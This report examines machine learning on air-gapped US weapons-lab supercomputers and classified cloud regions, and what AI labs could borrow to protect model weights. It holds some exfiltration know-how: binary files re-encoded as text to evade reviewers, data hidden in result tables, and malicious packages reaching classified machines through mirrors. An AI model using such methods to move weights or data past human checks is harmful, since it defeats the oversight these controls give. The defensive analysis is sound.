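# Machine learning on air-gapped supercomputers and secret cloud regions, and what AI labs can learn from them

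## What air-gapped supercomputers and secret cloud regions are

Air-gapped supercomputers and secret cloud regions are computing systems that have no connection to the internet because they hold classified information. The supercomputers belong to the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. A cloud region is a group of data centres that its provider runs as a self-contained unit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft own the secret regions and rent them to military and intelligence agencies.

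People train and run machine-learning models on air-gapped supercomputers and in secret cloud regions. They use much the same software as researchers elsewhere, most of it free on the internet, but they cannot download it to the machines they work on. Staff have to bring in each package and check each result before it leaves. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), work far more openly. One kind of file gives them a growing reason to study these isolated systems.

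### Model weights and why their theft matters

An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND argues for guarding the weights ahead of a lab's other secrets, largely because a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reported to be $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND then estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

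Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A lab can refuse a dangerous request or close an account only while the model runs on machines the lab controls, and it cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Theft by a foreign government is harder to prevent. RAND grades the protection of model weights on five levels, and a lab at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputes the assessment, saying that RAND made it without access to the company's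 internal systems. The newspaper's sources for the rating were two unnamed people, which would be thin evidence alone, but Anthropic had conceded much of the point in August. In a risk report that month, as Faisal recounts, the company excluded state attackers armed with previously unknown software flaws from the scope of its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

Classified computing is a natural precedent for AI labs because its builders assumed from the start that a capable foreign state would try to break in. Its users have also had years to learn the drawbacks of isolation.

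### Secret, Top Secret and the labels on a classified system

US officials classify information as Secret if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. Nuclear weapons data has a further label, Restricted Data, under a separate law, so the weapons laboratories do much of their work at a level called Secret/Restricted Data.

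Under the official US definition, which AKIT's *air gap (2)* reproduces in an Estonian security glossary, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only manually, under human control. Everyday usage is looser. AWS and Microsoft both describe their Top Secret regions as air-gapped, yet Microsoft's connects directly to classified government networks with many users. The gap separates that whole group of networks from the internet, rather than isolating each machine. Equipment that moved files across the gap automatically, even in one direction, would also fail the official definition's requirement for manual transfer. In practice, an air-gapped system is separated from the internet and from less secret networks, and data crosses only through controlled transfers.

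Before a system may handle classified information, an official must accredit it, which is also called granting an authority to operate. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The current text, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 2024. It requires the authorising official to be a government employee and someone else to carry out the security assessment. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. ODNI defines the decision as the explicit acceptance of a defined level of risk, so accreditation means that an official has reviewed and accepted the remaining risk, not that the system has been found secure.

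The companies' announcements also refer repeatedly to ICD 705 and Impact Level 6. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, sets uniform physical and technical rules for the rooms and buildings where people handle "sensitive compartmented information". This is intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance need specific approval to see. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold information up to Secret.

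Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarises the conditions for Impact Level 6, which give a fair picture of what separation means in a classified cloud. The provider must use dedicated infrastructure in buildings approved for classified work, connect it only to the Pentagon's Secret network, and accept citizenship restrictions on staff who can reach the data. Federal agencies may share equipment with each other, separated only by software, but customers outside the federal government must be on physically separate equipment.

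### The laboratories and the regions

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, opened in 1952 as a second centre for weapon design. Sandia National Laboratories, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, oversees all three. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories have since relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether the weapons would still work. They keep that work on classified networks, separate from the unclassified machines their staff use for open science. Livermore, for example, divides its computers into several network zones.

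The commercial side is newer. AWS won a $600 million cloud contract with the CIA and opened its first classified region soon afterwards. Microsoft followed with Azure Government, the public-sector branch of its cloud.

- **2014:** AWS opened Top Secret-East, in northern Virginia. AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.
- **2017:** AWS opened its first Secret region.
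- **April 2019:** Microsoft offered two Azure Government Secret regions as a private preview, with accreditation still pending, as covered in Intelligence Community News' *Microsoft announces Azure Government Secret private preview and DoD IL5 expansion*.
- **March 2020:** Azure Government Secret had its Impact Level 6 and ICD 503 approvals and was gaining a third region, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* (2020).
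- **August 2021:** Microsoft made Azure Government Top Secret generally available, with more than 60 services.
- **December 2021:** AWS opened Top Secret-West, more than 1,000 miles from its eastern twin. At that point Microsoft was its only rival with Top Secret accreditation, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data*.
- **October 2025:** AWS (2025) announced Secret-West, its second Secret region.

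In the summer of 2026, AWS opened Secret-West to defence contractors with the necessary clearances (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*). Before then, these firms often had to build their products in unclassified settings and then adapt them for classified use, at extra cost.

The laboratories' air-gapped supercomputers and the secret cloud regions developed separately, but they now overlap for at least some of the laboratories' work. On 30 June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with AWS, for Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud approved to process such data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, and NNSA wants it to connect the laboratories with the plants that make the weapons. It will also host NNSA's first workloads for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI that began by executive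 order in November 2025.

### Protecting data and protecting weights

A weapons laboratory protects data and designs. Its tools, including machine-learning libraries, come largely from outside and are mostly not secret. The routine traffic across its boundary is incoming software. The outputs that leave can be fairly small, such as a paper, a plot, or a table of results that a reviewer can read.

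A frontier AI lab makes the model weights it protects. The weights change daily during training, and researchers need to experiment on them throughout. Once the model is finished, the lab usually sells access to it, so the machines holding the weights must send answers to outside customers around the clock. RAND singled out this need for constant availability online as a serious limit on how far a company can isolate a commercial model. Reviewers could not read every answer before it went out. A model kept for the lab's own staff would be much more like the weapons laboratory's case.

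The AI lab has the easier job in some respects. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. Most people who use the weights also don't need to read the whole file, so a lab can give them an interface that returns only the model's outputs.

Design knowledge has neither advantage, since an expert can carry much of it out of the building in memory. The closer match for it inside an AI company is the know-how for building better models, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). This know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can be enough to reveal some of it. An AI lab therefore cannot adopt a weapons laboratory's rules unchanged. Some of them, such as the inspection of every outgoing document, are designed for secrets that leak in small pieces, and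 may be stricter than the weights alone require. The weapons laboratories also never had to run a public service from the machines that held their secrets, so they offer little guidance on how to do it.

### What the public evidence can show

Much about these systems is classified or commercially confidential, and the public material is uneven. The laboratories' user manuals are the most concrete source. They describe, often step by step, how to move files onto and off a classified machine, but they don't show how faithfully people follow the procedures or how long they wait. Technical reports by laboratory staff come closer to daily practice, though researchers are more likely to write up projects that worked.

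Companies use their own pages to publish what they want buyers to know. Microsoft, for example, describes Azure Government Secret as the only classified cloud with the highest form of Impact Level 6 approval, but the page has no date, so it is hard to check whether a rival has since gained the same approval. A provider's list of what its classified regions lack deserves more trust, because the provider gains nothing from admitting these gaps.

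Dated announcements are better for measuring delay. About eleven months passed between Azure Government Secret's private preview and the announcement of its accreditation, though the dates don't show whether engineering, paperwork or a shortage of government assessors caused the wait. The dates can also be hard to compare, because companies use "launch" for several different events. AWS announced in October 2025 that Secret-West was available, and Mitchell reported a launch of the same region in July 2026, when access to it changed.

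The public evidence on cost is mainly contracts and job notices, which give prices and the clearances employers ask for, but not the hours spent moving software across the air gap. Audits and breach reports are the best check on assurances about security, because they are written to find failures or explain one. They cover only failures that someone found and disclosed, so they can show that a safeguard failed but not how often it works. Expert assessments such as RAND's use judgement to fill in some of what these sources leave out, though RAND acknowledged that the people it interviewed sometimes disagreed significantly.

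## What Livermore's user manuals show about moving files in and out

Livermore Computing, the supercomputing centre of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), publishes much of its user documentation on the open web. Some of it explains how to move files between the unclassified and classified sides, including the commands to type. A user with the right account can send almost any file to the classified side without anyone's approval, usually within 15 minutes. Sending a file out requires special permission, two reviewers and a tape.

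### The zones

Livermore Computing groups its machines into zones according to the information they may hold. Most of the unclassified machines are in the Collaboration Zone, where LLNL allows export-controlled data and most "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts but does not classify. Two kinds of unclassified nuclear information, one of them about naval reactors, are too sensitive for that zone and belong in the Restricted Zone, which has fewer and smaller machines. Classified work takes place in the Secure Computing Facility, which may hold information up to Secret/Restricted Data and which LLNL describes as physically isolated from the unclassified zones. Livermore also has a second classified network, iSNSI, with its own transfer servers.

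The Restricted Zone dates from 2011. LLNL announced in *Bulletin 465* that it would open its unclassified machines to more outside users, including citizens of countries it considered sensitive, and move restricted work onto separate machines. According to LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, users can log in from the Restricted Zone to the Collaboration Zone, but not the other way around. Keeping restricted files out of the more open zone therefore depends partly on users obeying the rules, whereas LLNL gives users much less discretion over moving files off the classified side.

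### Sending a file in

The File Interchange Service (FIS) moves files between the unclassified and classified networks. Users need accounts on both, an approved plan for classified access and a computer coordinator's signature on a request form. The approval covers the person rather than each file, and it does not expire for incoming transfers. LLNL's *Quick Start Guide* also tells users to have a different PIN for each network.

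According to LLNL's manual for the service, users can connect only from a machine on the Livermore site, not remotely over the laboratory's virtual private network. The user copies the file into a folder called TO. Software scans these folders, queues new files within 5 minutes and sends them in batches across a one-way link. The file typically arrives within 10 to 15 minutes in a folder called FROM on a classified server, where the user logs in with a classified-side password to collect it.

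Many one-way links use an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. LLNL does not describe its own hardware, but users can see one effect of the design, since nobody gets a message confirming that a file has arrived. In 2014 LLNL told users to call the help desk if a file had not appeared after 15 minutes.

Because software moves the files, Livermore's classified side does not meet the official US definition of an air gap. This makes little difference to secrecy, since a program on the classified side cannot use the link to send anything back.

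The service also has some minor limits. It cannot transfer folders, and it changes spaces, hyphens and most other punctuation in file names to underscores. Python's installer uses the hyphens in a package's file name to separate the name from the version, so it could not interpret the file name of a package sent on its own. LLNL recommends packing the files into a single archive and unpacking it after the transfer.

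The one-way link has a capacity of 1 terabyte (TB). For very large one-off loads, users can choose tape, which has a capacity of 3 TB. Operators copy the waiting files onto a tape and carry it from the unclassified server to the classified one, generally within 4 hours.

Tape used to be the normal route. LLNL's *Technical Bulletins Catalog* lists its first bulletin about the one-way link in May 2013, and in February 2014 the laboratory made the link the default for incoming files. At that time the link accepted files of up to 10 gigabytes (GB), and LLNL asked users to submit no more than 20 GB at once. The capacity in the current manual is fifty times the 20 GB figure, but the two are not quite comparable because the earlier figure was a request to users, not the system's capacity.

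LLNL makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses, worms and Trojan horses in the files they send. The manual doesn't describe any automatic scan of incoming files, though LLNL may run one without advertising it. A hostile program that got through could corrupt results or delete files, but it would need a separate route out to steal data.

### Getting a file out

Most users cannot send anything out. They have a TO folder on the classified server, but the service does not transfer its contents. To get permission, a user must state which kinds of files they need to move and get a signature from a division leader or department head. The request form, LLNL's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), also assigns the user to a pool of derivative classifiers, who are employees trained and authorized to decide whether a document contains classified information. LLNL closes the account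 if the user does not renew it every year.

LLNL's guide for these reviewers sets out what happens to each file:

1. The user puts the file in the TO folder on the classified tape server and contacts a derivative classifier from the assigned pool.
2. The classifier moves the file into a review area that the user cannot reach, so the user cannot change it after the inspection.
3. The classifier copies the file to another classified machine and reads it in a text editor, while the original stays in the review area.
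4. A second derivative classifier reads the file and confirms that it is unclassified.
5. The first classifier marks the file "pass" or "fail". If it fails, the software deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied.
6. If it passes, operators carry it across on tape. This takes an hour or two, and the user then collects the file on the unclassified side.

The guide is not entirely consistent about the fourth step. Its step-by-step notes require a second reviewer, while its rules for reviewer pools let departments choose whether to add one. The notes probably reflect practice better, because a reviewer would have them open while doing the job.

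Only text files can take this route. LLNL tells reviewers to fail every binary file, meaning one that stores data in a form that people need software to interpret. Images and film go through a separate process with specially designated reviewers. The guide does not explain the rule, but the likely reason is that reviewers can't check what a binary file contains by reading it, as they can with text.

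The rule has a gap, because common software can rewrite any binary file as letters and digits. The result would count as text, so the protection would depend on reviewers refusing files they could not understand. Information hidden in the last decimal places of an ordinary table of results would be even harder to spot. The reviewers belong to pools set up by the user's organisation, and they usually begin by discussing the file with the user. That helps them recognise classified details in a specialised field, but it also makes the process better at catching honest mistakes than at stopping a determined insider.

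LLNL doesn't say how long the review itself takes, but it may well be the longest part of the process. The user has to find a reviewer, who has to find a colleague, and both have to read the file. A one-page summary might take minutes, but the log of a long computation could run to many thousands of lines. LLNL reminds authors on its form that even a document that passes needs a further review, under a Department of Energy order, before they release it outside the laboratory.

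### The daily package mirror

A machine-learning project can depend on dozens of software packages, which in turn depend on others, and sending each one through the File Interchange Service would be tedious. Livermore therefore keeps a mirror, which is a local copy of public software repositories, and refreshes it on a schedule. The mirror runs on a program called Nexus.

Livermore explained the arrangement in a bulletin for Python users. A researcher on the unclassified side runs the usual "pip install" command for a package. If the package isn't already in Nexus's store, Nexus fetches it from the Python Package Index, the main public repository for Python, and keeps a copy. Livermore copies the entire store to the classified side roughly every weekday morning, so users there can install the same packages. The store also handles npm packages for JavaScript, Maven packages for Java, and Docker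 containers.

The bulletin is undated but probably appeared in late 2022 or the first half of 2023. It is number 556 in LLNL's catalog, between bulletins for user meetings on 8 September 2022 and 29 June 2023. The mirror replaced the Python Wheelhouse, a shared collection that Livermore Computing had built partly so that users wouldn't have to transfer packages themselves. LLNL promised a shorter wait with the mirror.

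If a researcher installs a package that nobody at Livermore has used before on the unclassified side at noon on Monday, Nexus keeps a copy, and the package is usable on the classified side after Tuesday morning's transfer. A package installed on Friday afternoon is usable on Monday. The delay is about a day during the week and up to three days over a weekend, provided the transfer runs on schedule. A researcher who can't wait might download the package and its dependencies and send them as an archive over the one-way link. If a colleague has already installed the package, there may be no wait.

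The mirror contains only packages that people have requested. A user on the classified side who needs a package that nobody has installed must request it from an unclassified machine. The installer normally picks the build that suits the machine it runs on, so a package requested from a different type of machine may not work on the classified one.

The bulletin does not describe anyone approving a package or scanning it for malicious code before it moves to the classified side. If an attacker slipped harmful code into a new release of a popular package and one person at Livermore installed it on the unclassified side, every user on the classified side could install it by the next weekday morning. LLNL may have checks that it does not describe, but the published process relies on the public repository and on users being careful.

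An AI lab worried mainly about theft of its weights might accept this risk, because malicious code inside the boundary might be able to read the weights but would have no network connection to send them out. Isolation would protect much less against sabotage. The same code could spoil a training run or quietly alter the model, and the lab might not find out until the model was in use.

### What the limits mean for an AI model

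LLNL offers language models in all three zones, and the weights of any model developed outside must cross the boundary too. The published limits show what transferring them would involve for models of different sizes.

A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, occupies 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. That is about a seventh of the one-way link's capacity, so the model can enter as a single file. The transfer might take longer than the typical 15 minutes, because finishing in that time would require an average speed of about 1.2 gigabits per second, and the manual does not give the link's speed. Under the 2014 limits, the user would have had to cut the model into 14 pieces and send them two at a time.

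A model with a trillion parameters would occupy 2 TB, twice the link's capacity. The user could send it in one load by tape, or split the file and send the parts over the link, collecting and deleting each part before sending more.

Neither model could leave, because weights are binary files and the reviewers would have to refuse them whatever their size. Converting the smaller model to text with the most common encoding would expand it by a third, to about 187 GB, and two reviewers would then have to certify as unclassified text they couldn't interpret.

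This is the part of Livermore's system that a frontier AI lab could most easily copy. A ban on taking out binary files protects weights without requiring anyone to judge what each file contains, and it does not slow the software coming in. It would also block the removal of any model trained inside the boundary, so a lab that wanted to run the finished model elsewhere would need an exception with its own safeguards. Human reviewers also might not keep up with all the text and code that AI researchers would want to take out.

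### Containers and offline build tools

Researchers can avoid some problems with missing or mismatched packages by using a container, a file that bundles a program with the libraries and settings it needs. Containers suit isolated systems well because a researcher can build and test one on an unclassified machine, then transfer it as a single file.

By 2018, Sandia staff were also building most containers on unclassified networks and moving them to classified ones through an automated transfer service, according to *Containers on Production HPC Systems* (Warren, 2018). Warren gave 5 to 10 GB as the ideal container size and warned that users compete for the service. Sandia required approval for the software inside a container, but one built entirely from an operating system and applications it had already approved needed no further software approval. This gave researchers a reason to stay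 with approved components. LLNL's bulletin on the package mirror mentions no such requirement.

Los Alamos developed its own container software, Charliecloud. Users build a container on their own computer with the open-source tool Docker, then import it to the supercomputer (insideHPC, *How Charliecloud Simplifies Big Data Supercomputing at LANL*, 2017). Charliecloud's lead developer, Reid Priedhorsky, told insideHPC that data-analysis projects often needed different software from what the supercomputers already had. Container tools have traditionally needed administrator privileges, which the operators of a shared machine cannot safely give every user, but Charliecloud works without them. *HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020) gives Charliecloud's length as 1,000 lines of code, short enough for a security team to read in full. Neither account describes how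 a container reaches Los Alamos's classified machines.

The same concern about privileges affected Singularity, another container tool. Sandia approved it in 2018, but only with monitoring and extra security measures on the host machine. Warren listed its use of elevated privileges as one of the things that needed controls. Livermore has since decided to drop Singularity and has told users to move to an alternative called Podman. LLNL's *Singularity Retirement* cites security concerns and technical limitations as the reasons. Livermore publishes general instructions for building containers with Podman but keeps the part about the Secure Computing Facility behind a login.

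Sandia has also built a mirror for containers, with more checks than LLNL describes for its packages. *The Secure Container Image Mirror* (Grzybowski and Morse, 2023) describes how software on the first network looks for new containers and compares them with a list of those each team wants to copy. A scanner then reports any known vulnerabilities and rates their severity. If the most severe exceeds that container's limit, the mirror holds the container back. Otherwise, the mirror packs it with an authentication code computed from the file and a secret key, then sends it through a one-way link. Software on the second network recomputes the code to check for tampering or corruption.

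The mirror served six teams and had transferred hundreds of containers. The median transfer took about three and a half minutes, and no container had arrived corrupted. When the one-way link was working poorly, though, a transfer could take up to two and a half days. The system that stored and scanned the containers took an average of 7 hours to restore after an error. The link returns no receipt, so the sending side cannot tell whether a container arrived. The developers therefore planned to resend containers from time to time.

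Grzybowski and Morse say that the two networks had different compliance levels, but not whether either was classified. Their results still suggest that a lab can add an automatic security check to incoming software with little delay. But a scanner of this kind compares software with lists of known vulnerabilities, so it would probably miss malicious code that nobody had reported.

Some supercomputer software has to be compiled for the processors it will run on. Spack, a free tool that LLNL developed, automates this, and its catalogue includes PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main machine learning frameworks. Before Spack can do anything else, it has to download a few helper programs, including one that works out which package versions are compatible. It then normally downloads source code as it needs it. Both kinds of download fail on an isolated machine.

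Spack's *Bootstrapping* gives a procedure for air-gapped systems. The user runs a command on a connected machine to gather the helper programs into a folder, moves the folder to the isolated machine, and registers it there as a trusted source. Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)* explains how an isolated site can install the packages themselves from a local store of source-code archives. At Livermore, a user could pack either collection into one file and send it over the one-way link. An AI lab could use the same free tools without help from the government.

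A lab can also lose a source of software for commercial reasons. In February 2027, LLNL will begin blocking the paid channels of Anaconda, which distributes ready-built Python packages, because the licence has become too expensive. Projects that rely on those channels will have to get their packages elsewhere.

### The classified network the laboratories share

Los Alamos publishes less than Livermore about moving files across the boundary. LLNL's *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms* shows that Los Alamos names its networks by colour, with red for classified work and yellow and turquoise for unclassified. The full instructions require a Los Alamos login. Martinez and colleagues describe the laboratory's restricted networks as a "dark site" that nobody can reach from the internet, but do not explain how users get files into it.

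Livermore's *Tri-Lab Data Transfer Tools* lists commands for copying files among the classified systems at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia over a shared classified network. According to Livermore's *Tri-Lab GitLab Cross-Site CI Runners*, programmers at Los Alamos and Sandia can have their code built and tested automatically on El Capitan, Livermore's classified supercomputer. Programmers at Livermore and Sandia can do the same on Crossroads at Los Alamos.

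Once software is inside one laboratory, it can reach the others without crossing from the unclassified side again. That saves work, but a malicious package could enter through whichever laboratory checks incoming software least carefully. Users still need an account at the other site, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Laboratories may also need to exchange far more data than the File Interchange Service handles. Martinez and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to move more than 100 TB of sensitive data to Los Alamos from another national laboratory within days, which is over a hundred times the capacity of Livermore's one-way link. Such a transfer requires a dedicated fibre connection with encryption equipment at both ends, and they estimate that the infrastructure alone costs more than $1 million a year. An AI lab that trained one model across several isolated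 data centres would need private connections of this kind, because the sites would have to exchange weight updates throughout the training run.

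## What laboratory reports show about running machine learning inside

Livermore Computing tested El Capitan, its largest supercomputer, on the unclassified side for months before moving it to the classified network. The lab also keeps smaller machines of the same design on the unclassified side, where staff can develop code before running it on secret data. Staff have had language models on the classified side since April 2025, but they wait months for new ones and mostly lack the commercial models that colleagues on the unclassified side use.

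### El Capitan before isolation

El Capitan can perform up to 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, more than 22 times as many as its predecessor, Sierra, according to Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024). *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how the laboratory brought it into service. The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, delivered the first compute blades, the trays that hold the processors, in March 2024 and the last in May. Administrators got access in June, followed by the first users, who worked in the Collaboration Zone. The laboratory accepted the machine in October and moved it to the classified network in March 2025.

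The move happened on schedule. Livermore officials had said in December that it would take place in mid-March (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*). A few days beforehand, *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) told users that it would begin on 17 March and that production work would start in September. By 14 October, El Capitan was in the planned round of production work (Gonsiorowski, 2025, *LC User Meeting*). The machine had at most nine months of open use, then about six months on the classified side before regular production.

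HPE and the laboratory used the open period for the work that needed the most outside help. HPE installed the hardware and ran 14 sets of benchmarks, which are standard programs for measuring performance. The benchmarks covered fields such as cosmology, fluid flow and climate, and one of them, LBANN, trains neural networks. LeGendre and Bertsch don't give the results. Laboratory staff adapted the operating system to the new AMD processors and scaled up Flux, the software that assigns jobs to parts of the machine.

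A Livermore tool called Spindle fixes a problem that affects machine learning in particular. A Python program loads many small files when it starts, and if thousands of nodes (the individual computers in the cluster) load them at once, the requests can overwhelm the shared file system and slow everyone's work. Spindle collects the files and caches them on storage close to each node. El Capitan is the first system to use Spindle by default, and the tool's developers tuned it for AI workloads.

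Before the laboratory could certify the machine as ready, staff had to run at least three unclassified codes from the weapons simulation programme:

- **Ares** simulated the mixing of fluids on a grid of 97.5 billion cells. It ran four times as fast on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes as on 4,096 of Sierra's, or about eight times as fast per node.
- **Marbl** simulated an experiment in which a shock wave makes the boundary between two fluids unstable, also on 2,048 nodes.
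- **Miranda** ran a detailed wind-tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes.

Before classified operations began, El Capitan also ran a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing (LLNL, 2026). LLNL says the system is 10 billion times faster than existing methods. Some prize work may have overlapped with the move, because England and colleagues listed finishing Gordon Bell entries by 15 April among the first activities after 17 March.

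Some physical security was in place before the network changed. The machine room normally barred phones and other electronics, and a reporter for ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) got in with a phone only because it was the day of the dedication ceremony. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* reports that Livermore had also used an older machine for open work before isolating it.

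### Why testing is harder after the move

While testing a new supercomputer, the people who run it constantly exchange information with the people who built it. When a program crashes, the developers want its logs and often a copy of what was in memory. A user on the unclassified side can send both in minutes. On the classified side, two reviewers would first have to read the logs, and they would have to refuse the memory copy because it is a binary file. The repaired software could then come in quickly over the one-way link, so most of the delay would come from sending out the information needed to find the fault.

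People are also harder to bring in. An HPE engineer without a clearance could help on the open machine but could not log in to the classified one. The unclassified users whose everyday work had exposed faults also lost access. Vendor work continued, though, and England and colleagues listed further vendor and system development among the later steps.

The laboratory also had to repeat some work. El Capitan's file system started empty after the move, and England and colleagues warned users that no data would survive it. Selected early users then checked that the system still worked, while staff from the three weapons laboratories brought over their codes and validated them. The six months between the move and production include all of this work, so the time lost to isolation was at most six months. LeGendre and Bertsch don't report what went wrong, and they wrote their summary to show that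 the laboratory had met its milestone.

An AI company could prepare a new data centre in the same order. It could install the hardware with the vendor's full help, train a low-value model on it, and then isolate the data centre before loading valuable weights. This works less well for later upgrades because the secrets are already inside.

### The unclassified twins

With El Capitan now isolated, Livermore needs somewhere to develop code for it. The contract that supplied El Capitan also supplied two smaller systems of the same family. Tuolumne, a tenth of El Capitan's size, is in the Collaboration Zone, and RZAdams is in the Restricted Zone. Livermore covers all three in one user guide. Tuolumne has the same AMD processors as El Capitan and ranked 12th in the world, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*.

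Livermore was already planning Tuolumne, an unclassified companion to El Capitan, when construction of El Capitan began. Livermore Computing's chief technology officer, Bronis de Supinski, described the machine at the time in Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*. The same contract also gave Livermore three early-access machines, each with a single rack of compute blades. Livermore placed one in each zone, so programmers on the classified side had a small machine of their own for trying out code.

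The machines also share machine-learning software. Livermore Computing has built its own optimised versions of PyTorch, which Gonsiorowski lists as usable on El Capitan, Tuolumne, RZAdams and the three early-access machines. A researcher can write a training program on Tuolumne, debug it with public or invented data, and send it over the one-way link to run on El Capitan with classified data. The researcher finds most of the faults on Tuolumne, where it is easy to ask for help, and nothing has to leave the classified side until there are results.

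Some faults will still appear only on the larger machine. In March 2025, Tuolumne normally limited jobs to 256 nodes, though users could ask for more. The Miranda test used 4,096. Invented data can also be cleaner than classified data, so a program that works on the first may fail on the second for reasons its author cannot describe to anyone outside.

Some of the system software on the open machines is pre-release, and LLNL asks users to submit papers, presentations and data from any El Capitan system, even an open one, for review before publishing them.

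Engineers at an AI lab could use a small twin outside the secure area to test training code without touching valuable weights, but this would do little to protect the code itself. A weapons laboratory can often separate a general-purpose program from the secret data it processes. Much of an AI lab's know-how, however, is in its training code, so the lab would have to guard the twin too or develop its most sensitive methods elsewhere.

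### LLamaMe, a language model service in every zone

Livermore's language model service, LLamaMe, offers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It had a limited release in the two unclassified zones in September 2024 (Venezuela 2025, *LLamaMe (LLM) API*). It reached the classified zone seven months later, in April 2025, and has been generally available in all three zones since then (Venezuela 2025, *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa*).

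Users reach a model through an API, a connection that lets a program send text and receive the answer. LLNL's example uses OpenAI's Python library with a Livermore address, so a program written for a commercial model may need few changes. Each user gets a key that expires after 30 days. By default, a user can send 20 requests a minute, up from 10 in March 2025.

Venezuela's presentations and LLNL's bulletins record how the range of available models grew. Context length is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once.

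| Date | Zone | Model | Context length (tokens) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Collaboration | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | 4,096 | 2 Nvidia A100 |
| | Restricted | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1 Nvidia A100 |
| | Classified (planned) | Mixtral 8x7B | Undecided | 4 Nvidia H100 |
| October 2025 | Collaboration | Llama 3.3 70B | 64,000 | 2 Nvidia A100 |
| | Restricted | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1 Nvidia A100 |
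| | Classified | Llama 3.3 70B | 110,000 | 4 Nvidia H100 |
| By late March 2026 | Collaboration | Llama 3.3 70B | 64,000 | 4 Nvidia A100, shared |
| | | gpt-oss-120b | 64,000 | |
| | Restricted | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 2 Nvidia A100 |
| | | Llama 3.3 70B | 32,768 | 16 AMD MI250, shared |
| | | Codestral 22B | 32,768 | |
| | | Llama 4 Scout | 128,000 | |
| | | gpt-oss-120b | Not given | |
| | Classified | Llama 3.3 70B | 110,000 | 2 Nvidia H100 |
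| | | gpt-oss-20b | 128,000 | 1 Nvidia H100 |
| | | E5-Mistral 7B | 32,768 | 1 Nvidia H100 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 24 AMD MI250, apparently shared |
| | | Llama 4 Scout | 128,000 | |
| | | gpt-oss-120b | 131,072 | |

The classified side had the better version of the service in 2025. Both it and the Collaboration Zone ran Llama 3.3 70B, but the classified copy ran on four H100 GPUs instead of two older A100s and could handle 110,000 tokens, roughly a full-length novel, instead of 64,000. The extra memory probably explains the higher limit. A model needs spare memory to process a long text, and this one's 140 GB of weights leave 20 GB free on two 80 GB GPUs and 180 GB on four.

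The comparison holds only for LLamaMe. By October 2025 Livermore also had two unclassified clusters, one with 28 nodes and one with 16, and each node had four H100s. Together they had 176 H100s, compared with the four used for the classified language model. The classified side has other machines, but these figures don't support a broader claim that classified hardware is ahead.

In October Venezuela expected the classified service to grow to eight H100s. When LLNL announced the larger set of classified models, it listed four H100s across three models and 24 AMD GPUs for the other models. LLNL had halved the number of GPUs running Llama 3.3 without shortening its context, probably by storing the weights at lower precision.

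### How far the models trail their public release

The two bulletins that announced a wider choice of models are undated, but LLNL's catalogue lists both, number 596 for the unclassified side and number 598 for the classified side, between the notices for the user meetings of 14 October 2025 and 25 March 2026. The starting date for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models is 5 August 2025, the date SaylorTwift's *Add evaluation results from GPT-OSS paper* gives for the results in their model card. The other release dates are the days Meta published each Llama model.

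| Model | Public release | Arrival on the classified side | Update lag | Delay behind the unclassified side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
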